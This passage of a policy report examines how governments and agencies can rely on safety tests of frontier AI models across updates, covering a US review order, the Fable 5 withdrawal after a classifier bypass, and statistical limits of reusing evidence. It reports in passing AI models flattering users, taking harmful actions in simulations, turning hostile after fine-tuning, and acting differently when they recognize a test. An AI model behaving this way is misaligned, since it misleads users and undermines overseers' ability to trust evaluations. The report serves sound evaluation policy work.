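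The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release to *other trusted partners*, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer three days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers haven't finished in time, or if they find a problem and the developer disagrees.

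Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only that section, so it doesn't take away powers that the government has, or believes it has, under other laws.

The order also puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge, though they have less experience of this work. It doesn't name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. The Brennan Center noted that CISA has lost a third of its staff under the current administration. The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to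 catch mistakes.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology. When a classifier detects a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders of important software, through a program called Project Glasswing.

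The US government, the British institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers then found a way around the safeguards, and their report reached the government. On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

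The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the bypass grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that several weaker models, including some of its competitors', had found the same flaws. The government's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts.

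The Amazon finding doesn't necessarily mean the earlier testers did poor work. Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably find narrow ways around the safeguards, and it had concentrated on preventing universal ones. But the company and the government hadn't agreed beforehand how bad a bypass would have to be to justify withdrawing a model, and more testing before launch wouldn't have settled that question.

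Anthropic has since started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. This would help anyone relying on a test, since the jailbreaks testers find can range from a minor problem to an emergency.

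The government reversed its order in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for every organization the administration hadn't explicitly approved.

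As a result, Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government was mainly approving the users, since a power company with a known security team is less likely to misuse Mythos 5 than an anonymous customer is to misuse Fable 5. But in that case, the approval is weak evidence that the model would be safe with anyone else.

On June 30, the government lifted the remaining controls, and both models were available again the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

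### What the test of the new safeguard covered

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique that Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

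If that praise also applies to the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the June 12 order, because CAISI and the officials who issued the order both belong to the Commerce Department. CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, or the department may have wanted more than very strong safeguards. A published CAISI report could have clarified this.

The 99 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, how much the testers varied the technique, or whether CAISI checked the figure. A classifier trained on one technique should be good at stopping it, but it is harder to know how well it would stop a new one. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30, and it set up a program for outside researchers to submit new bypasses.

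The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Before the change, fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered the safeguards. A benefits caseworker would probably rarely notice the change, but the agency's programmers might, and some of their answers would come from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic tells users when this happens.

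The announcement describes no test of whether Fable 5 reads payslips correctly or treats applicants fairly, so the benefits agency couldn't take the model's return on July 1 as approval for its own use.

### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at about the time the executive order required. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

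The review framework was still secret in September, when a coalition from the left and the right asked for it to be published. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large companies had read it by then, but open-source developers had mostly been left out. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the administration still hadn't released it.

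The government has good reasons to keep part of the testing secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which skills the government worries about most. But De Mooy points out that the US government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the strength of an encryption system, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The administration could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limit and the possible outcomes.

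### Voluntary review or licensing in practice?

On paper, the review is voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create a new mandatory regime unless a law authorizes one. A developer could apparently release its model on day 31 even if the testers were unhappy, or never submit it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary "in name only". Its main evidence is what happened to Anthropic and, two weeks later, to OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the staggered rollout of GPT-5.6 "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration had agreed.

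The legal threat behind this may be weaker than it looks. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over such access, which suggests that the department may not have it yet. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But even an unlawful order can keep a product off the market for weeks, and few companies would want to risk that.

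"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of Anthropic's position, because Lutnick's conditions also apply to its future models. It is less certain whether the phrase fits other companies. OpenAI called its limited release a "short-term step", and no developer is publicly known to have refused a review and released a covered model anyway. If one did so without consequences, the claim that reviews are voluntary would be much more plausible.

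An agency might get more from a proper licensing system. A license normally comes with published requirements, so its holder can show which ones it has met. Under the current arrangement, a developer may wait for the government's agreement and still have nothing specific to show a customer. Several bills before Congress would create a regulator.

### Could the benefits agency rely on these tests?

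Reuse worked for cloud security because FedRAMP produces a file that other agencies can read. For a model test, the file would need to include the scope of the test, the exact version of the model, the method and the result. The benefits agency would find much of this missing:

| What the agency needs | UK institute's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CAISI's test of Fable 5's safeguards | NSA's tests under the order |
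|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four areas | Safeguards before and after the change | Advanced hacking ability |
| Model version | Final version, unless the system card notes otherwise | Fable 5 with the old and new safeguards | No public list |
| Method | Summary in the system card | Not public | Classified |
| Result | Summary in the system card | One sentence from Anthropic | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

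Test results depend on which version of a model the agency tested. Tests of Fable 5 on June 10 and July 2 would have covered the same underlying model behind different filters, under the same name. Bigger changes can make an old result badly misleading. eWeek reported that in an Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation doesn't predict real-world behavior.

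Classified findings can still be reused in some cases. A Pentagon official with the right clearance could presumably read the NSA's findings before approving a model for GenAI.mil, but a housing official probably couldn't. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but doesn't mention the agencies that buy the models. It also directs the government to help agencies get covered models for cyber defense, where appropriate. An agency could therefore get a model through the order without seeing the results of the testing that the order set up.

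Even a complete NSA report on hacking ability would not address the agency's main worries, which are mistakes about eligibility and hidden instructions in uploaded letters. The most useful evidence on hidden instructions may come from a private security company, Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test of resistance to such instructions. That result is a better starting point for the agency than a classified hacking score, though the agency would still have to test letters with hidden instructions on its own system.

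Government tests can do some good even if no agency reads the results. If CAISI finds a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, every customer gets a safer model. The benefits agency then faces less risk but has no more assurance than before, because it can't tell whether the testers looked for the problem it cares about.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside assessors such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, government-funded research centers that already work with classified material. Officials with security clearances would keep the final decision, much as in FedRAMP. Unlike FedRAMP's assessors, the centers wouldn't take money from the companies whose products they examine. This would make the tests more trustworthy, but it would help the benefits agency only if the assessors also wrote something it could read.

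### Could another country rely on them?

Foreign governments are in a worse position than the benefits agency. They are even less likely to see classified American results, and in June they lost access to Fable 5 overnight, as did everyone else. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Conner also asked whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, even the British institute could lose the access it has had until now.

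The EU's AI Act lets its AI Office gather evidence by demanding documents from developers and evaluating general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the American order's classified threshold. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that nobody has settled how much access an evaluator needs.

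Countries without such powers mostly have to rely on what the developer writes. In Norway, a center at the research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to evaluate the models. Such a comparison can show whether a developer's claims can be checked, but the claims still need to be tested.

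### What joint tests have shown

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before each was released. They published a report on each model, which gave outsiders more information than they have had from CAISI's tests of Fable 5. Each institute ran its own set of hacking exercises, so their scores weren't directly comparable. The institutes warned in both reports that the testers had limited time and that the findings were preliminary.

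An international network of AI institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024, addressed comparability more directly. In its first exercise, institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text, and on its use of several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered more languages and then agents. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers about whether an answer was safe.

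By July 2025, the network was using its joint tests of agents mainly to study testing methods, not to rank models. One choice it examined was how many attempts to give an agent. An agent that succeeds at a hacking task in 20 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same task and correctly report success rates of 20 percent and 89 percent.

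The institutes could discover such differences because they shared their settings. A government that is told only that the model passed can't make that comparison. To accept another country's test in place of its own, a government would need to know at least the exact model version, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and how the testers graded the answers. Testers could publish most of that without revealing the test questions.

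## How much does a test of one model say about the next?

A test result applies only to the exact version tested. An official at the benefits agency who relies on a test of GPT-5.5 after the caseworkers have moved to GPT-5.6 is assuming that the new model is at least as good at the task. That may well be true, but it isn't certain, and simple arithmetic shows how much less confident the official can be.

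### The rule of three

Suppose the agency runs 3,000 old applications through the model and finds no mistakes. A model that fails on a share p of applications would get all 3,000 right with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent, and lower when p is higher. The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

The same reasoning works for any number of trials, n. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

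The rule assumes that the test applications resemble the ones caseworkers will get, that somebody would notice every mistake, and that the trials are independent. If 500 of the applications include the same standard letter from one large landlord, a model that can read the letter passes 500 times, but the agency learns little more than it would from a few of them. Salako and Zhao (2022) derive cautious reliability claims for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

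Rare but serious failures are much harder to rule out. The agency might tolerate one misread payslip in a thousand, but not leaks of bank statements that often. To show that leaks happen less than once in a million uses, it would need three million trials without a leak. Carmakers have the same problem. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo claimed about 20 million miles at the time.

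### What an update costs

The provider then replaces the model, and the official thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the successor is no worse. The new model can miss the target only if the old model missed it or the new one is worse. The first has a 5 percent chance, despite the old model's clean test, and the second has a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one is true is therefore at most 15 percent, so the official can be at least 85 percent confident that the new model meets the target.

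This is a lower bound rather than a best estimate, because a successor could be slightly worse than the old model and still fail less than 0.1 percent of the time. The calculation also treats "95 percent confidence" as a probability, which is not strictly correct. An official who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would get a probability of almost exactly 95 percent, but one who had strong doubts about the model would get a lower one.

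Each further update lowers the floor by another ten points. After five updates without fresh tests, the floor is 45 percent, and after ten it is zero. If the official assumes that the errors are independent, the figure after five updates is still only about 56 percent. Five updates may not take long, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to GPT-6.2 in November, which is three steps in about seven months.

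Better evidence for each update would slow the loss. If the official could be 99 percent sure each time, the floor after five updates would be 90 percent. The agency could also compare the newest model directly with the one it originally tested. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes this approach mathematically for AI systems that modify themselves. Adding up separate bounds requires a margin for error for every accepted change, while a direct comparison with the starting system requires only one. In the agency's case, a direct comparison that justified 90 percent confidence would give a floor of 85 percent instead of 45.

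To compare a new model with the old one, the agency needs the old model or a record of its answers. Providers retire old versions of closed models, a problem that *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) raises for researchers. The answers are easy to save while the old model is still available.

### What 300 fresh trials add

The agency might instead run a short test on the new model, say 300 applications, and again find no mistakes. By themselves, these trials only show that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A test of this size would usually catch a large rise in the failure rate but miss a small one. A model that failed 0.1 percent of the time would make no mistakes in 74 percent of such tests, and one that failed slightly more often would do almost as well. But a model that failed 1 percent of the time would make no mistakes in only about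 5 percent of them.

How far the 300 trials raise the earlier figures depends on what the official thinks a good or bad successor would look like. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Assumption about the new model | Starting from 85% | Starting from 45% |
|---|---|---|
| If it meets the target, it fails 0.1% of the time; if it misses, barely more often | 85% | 45% |
| If it meets the target, it almost never fails; if it misses, it fails barely more than 0.1% of the time | 88% | 52% |
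| If it meets the target, it fails 0.1% of the time; if it misses, it fails 1% of the time | 99% | 93% |

So 300 trials are valuable if the main worry is that the update badly broke something, but they barely help detect a small decline, whatever statistical method is used.

But the benefits agency can test a new model more easily than a carmaker can. It already has 3,000 applications whose correct outcome it knows, and running them through the model takes computer time and some checking, not millions of miles of driving. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures after a model update, while claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. For a task like this one, the agency can run the same test on the new model, so it may not need to carry over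 the old results at all.

If staff keep adjusting their instructions to the model until it gets all 3,000 test applications right, that result is no longer good evidence that the model will get new ones right. Staff should keep some applications back for the final check.

### Proven in use

Engineers have argued about this problem for decades. They make a "proven-in-use" argument when they claim that a component needs less testing in a new setting because it has worked well in another. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives the conditions for such an argument from the mathematics of rare random failures. The components being compared and their operating environments have to be similar, and somebody has to record every failure and all the time in use. Even a bug fix usually makes a component a different one for this purpose.

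Their best-known example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4. Because the software had worked well on Ariane 4, the engineers tested it less for the new rocket. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. On its first flight, in 1996, this caused an error that crashed both the main and backup computers, and the rocket was lost. The same code failed because its environment had changed. With a new AI model, the code changes too, even if the caseworkers do exactly what they did before.

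A group of researchers, many of them from City, University of London, has tried to give such arguments a firmer basis. Bayesian statistics normally requires an assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts, but few people hold such detailed beliefs. Under the group's method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support, such as "I am 80 percent sure it fails less than once in 10,000 uses". The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with those statements. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method, and Povyakalo and colleagues with using it to find the lowest probability that a system will survive its next uses.

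*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines replacement software that its makers believe to be an improvement. It shows that an assessor who starts from the old program's reliability estimate can be overconfident after testing the new program, even when certain that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail in half of all trials. The new one is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails in 0.2 percent of trials. After 300 trials without a failure, the assessor could be practically certain that the old program was perfect, but only about 65 percent sure of the new one, because its rarer failures are harder to detect.

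Old evidence can also count for much less than new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through a city's winter without failure and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no worse than winter, partly because bad conditions occur less often. The target is again a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent. After 200 failure-free summer trials and no winter ones, the assessor is 84.4 percent confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter trials raises that confidence only to 89.9 percent. Those 1,000 winter trials replace about 120 summer trials.

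More winter driving wouldn't help much, because the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse limits the confidence it can provide. The simple sum has the same kind of limit. Even if the benefits agency were certain that GPT-5.5 met the target, a 90 percent belief that its successor is no worse would guarantee only 90 percent confidence that the successor meets it too. Still, the three researchers reject both reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. Their example shows why, since 120 trials are worth having, particularly if each one is expensive.

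### Why AI models are a poor fit

Someone has to justify the 90 percent. In the car example, the assessor can compare weather records for the two seasons. With ordinary software, an engineer can read which lines changed. Training a new model changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody can yet tell from them how the model will handle a tenancy agreement. A provider can also change other parts of the service. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists, among others, the hidden instructions given to the model, the filters, and the routing that decides which model answers.

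Some of the older theory also assumes that software may be free of faults, in which case it never fails, however long it runs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a way to certify software that starts from an assessor's confidence that it has no faults, based on the strict standards used to develop it. That is a reasonable hope for a small program that controls a valve, but nobody expects a frontier model to avoid every mistake, such as misreading a letter.

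Whether a successor is "no worse" also depends on the risk. A successor that is better at reading payslips, which reduces the benefits agency's risk, is probably also better at finding flaws in software, which increases the risk to somebody else. Developers try to make each model more capable than the last, and an official should usually expect its dangerous abilities to grow too. For those abilities, the 90 percent belief is therefore wrong from the start.

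An average score can also hide a large decline in one category. *TAME* (2026) tested rules that let a self-improving AI system keep a change only if its average score wouldn't fall. With a strict statistical guarantee, none of more than 600,000 accepted changes lowered the true average. But scores in individual categories still fell by as much as 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, unless the rule protected categories separately. Similarly, a model that handles ordinary tenancies slightly better and shared tenancies much worse could still pass the agency's test overall.

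### Results that didn't carry over

A stark recent example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while both newer models did so in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and succeeded in all of them.

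The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. They do show, however, that a reassuring result for one model can be weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's best model in July couldn't break into a network like this, but its successor could. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced, based on new evaluations, that it could not rule out its highest risk level for hacking.

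A pass-or-fail test can make progress look more sudden than it is. A second tester, the security company Irregular, found large but less dramatic differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. On an earlier 32-step AISI range, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in three of ten attempts, AISI reported. A record of only whether each model finished would have left out that Opus completed half the steps on average.

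A model's behavior can also change within a generation. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. By the company's account, its standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. The people who approved it probably had decent evidence that it was no worse on everything they had measured.

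An agency can cause a change like this itself by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the agency's own examples. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, could undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and that even harmless training data weakened it somewhat. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. A benefits agency might fine-tune a model on old case files, and the developer's safety tests of the original model wouldn't cover the result.

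The most relevant evidence for the agency may come from a more routine task, judging whether documents are relevant to a search. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini and the instructions stayed the same, the newer model got wrong 28 percent of the judgments that the older one had got right. That was the worst result under one set of instructions, not a typical one, but the study found such losses in all six model families it covered, even where the newer model's overall score improved. Agencies often update a model in the same way, by changing its name in the software and leaving everything else alone.

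Models may also act differently when they recognize a test, so even a fresh result can mislead.

### How stable are close versions?

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12. At 95 percent confidence for each model, GPT-6 Astra succeeds at least 76 percent of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra at least 78 percent. An official who had used GPT-6 Astra's result to predict GPT-6.2 Astra's would have been right.

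But Constantin also reports that the median successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and from $429 to $168. The older model already succeeded every time on this test, so the newer one could not improve on its success rate. An attacker who needs less than half the time and money is still a greater threat to defenders.

A new version of a model can also differ from the previous one more than its name suggests. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step range, and that the newer one finished in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten. With so few attempts, identical models would often differ this much by luck. But the newer version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions at a much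 lower rate than Mythos 5, so an assessor who relied on the figure for Mythos 5 would have greatly overestimated the rate for the new model.

Close versions of a model are probably more alike than distant ones, so it makes sense to ask for less new evidence about a close version. But a version number is weak evidence of closeness because the developer chooses it. An assessor would learn more from what the developer changed in training and from how the two versions answer the same questions.

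### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU already lets developers rely on an earlier model's assessment. Companies can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. For each risk, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. US regulators clear many medical devices through a broadly similar comparison.

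The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
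- Its scores on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant dangerous abilities are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update to regulators. The developer still has to do its own assessment and explain why the model qualifies. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so skipping outside evaluation could save about a month.

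The code rightly requires the new model to be no *more* capable than the model it is compared with, so GPT-6 Astra could not have qualified against GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking. Most new flagship models would fail for the same reason. The provision is mainly useful for smaller, cheaper models and modest updates, where a "no worse" claim is most plausible.

The benchmark condition is harder to satisfy properly than it sounds, because similar scores on a small benchmark are weak evidence that the difference between two models is negligible. If two models each get about half the answers right on a 100-question benchmark, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 14 points. To narrow that to one point, the developer would need roughly 19,000 questions, or fewer if it compared the models question by question. *TAME* found a similar problem. With 100 test items, a change needed a margin of 0.19 before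 the rule could guarantee no loss, and only one change passed in 18,000 runs. The code tells developers to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no number.

A saturated benchmark is even worse. If the reference model solves every task, its successor can't score higher and so meets the condition automatically. Success rates on Zero Energy alone would have shown no difference between the two Astra models. The code requires up-to-date benchmarks, which helps if regulators enforce that requirement.

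Catching harmful tendencies depends on the third condition, which covers only known differences. The GPT-4o update might have met it, because when OpenAI released the update, a few testers had felt uneasy but OpenAI had no measurement of the model's excessive flattery. Such flattery probably isn't a systemic risk under the code, but a model with a dangerous tendency that nobody had tested for could meet the condition in the same way.

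The code also leaves it somewhat unclear whether version C can qualify by resembling version B if B itself qualified by resembling A. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and B arguably hasn't, because it skipped work that the code treats as part of that assessment. If regulators accept this reading, every new model must be compared with one that completed the full assessment, and the official's floor stays near 85 percent in the arithmetic above. If they don't, the floor could fall to 45 percent after five versions, as each "minor" increase in capability adds to the last. When a reference model turns out to be unsafe, developers have up to six months to find another one or do the work they skipped.

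### When do developers test again?

The code uses broader triggers for changes to a model already on the market. A developer must update its risk report if further training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can do or tends to do. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. FedRAMP, by contrast, lets a provider add a model and give notice afterward.

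Developers have also set their own thresholds, many based on computing power. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set the threshold at a doubling. Its 2025 version relied more on judgment and covered smaller updates if they brought an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. All three companies have revised these early policies.

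Compute is a reasonable trigger for retesting a model's dangerous abilities, which tend to grow with compute, but a poor trigger for retesting its behavior. Training GPT-4o on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples took a tiny fraction of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train the model, so no threshold of this kind would have triggered a retest. A retest triggered by an "unexpectedly significant" gain depends on the developer first running some test that reveals the gain.

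*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a more explicit arrangement. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The paper's example allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and software tools, and for additional training that uses up to 10 percent of the computing power of the original training. Once that allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case. This is better than an indefinite approval because everybody knows in advance when the approval will end.

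Their sketch also defines an unacceptable risk as an annual chance of at least one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million system-years without such an event to show that the risk was lower. No developer can do that by testing, so developers have to argue that the model can't cause the harm or that its safeguards will hold. A successor could invalidate the first argument just by being more capable, as the Astra models did with Zero Energy.

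Fixed intervals are risky when progress speeds up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In the six months between routine reports under the EU code, the length grows about 2.4 times at the faster rate and about 1.7 times at the slower one. Developers who set a safety margin in November 2025 would have found it much too small by spring.

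Customers usually can't tell whether a developer has followed its own threshold. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for checking this from public information, including whether the developer names the exact version it evaluated and whether it repeats and republishes the safety evaluation after an update. If the developer doesn't name the version, the benefits agency doesn't know how many updates separate the tested model from the one its caseworkers use, so it can't tell whether its floor is 85 percent or 45 percent.

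## How has approval on earlier evidence worked in medicine and aviation?

Regulators of medicine and aviation have long approved products on incomplete evidence or on evidence from earlier products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a new device because it resembles an older one, a new drug because of early signs that it works, and some future software changes because it has already approved the plan for making them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a changed version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Researchers and investigators have since studied the recalls, failed drugs and crashes that followed.

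### Medical devices that resemble older ones

Most medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). About 99 percent of the more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has authorized since 1976 took this route, according to *Beyond the 510(k)*. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial, while 510(k) often requires only laboratory tests and a description of the device (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*).

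The 510(k) route saves time. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo, the route for moderate-risk devices without a suitable predicate. Unfamiliar devices are harder to review, which probably explains some of the gap.

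A 510(k) predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled an earlier device, and the EU's code of practice for AI doesn't clearly allow the equivalent for models. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 predicates for the AI devices of 2024, and 137 of them had themselves been cleared through 510(k). *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes the danger that each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, perhaps in its materials or the part of the body it treats, but the differences add up over repeated clearances. Small doubts add up in a similar way over repeated model updates.

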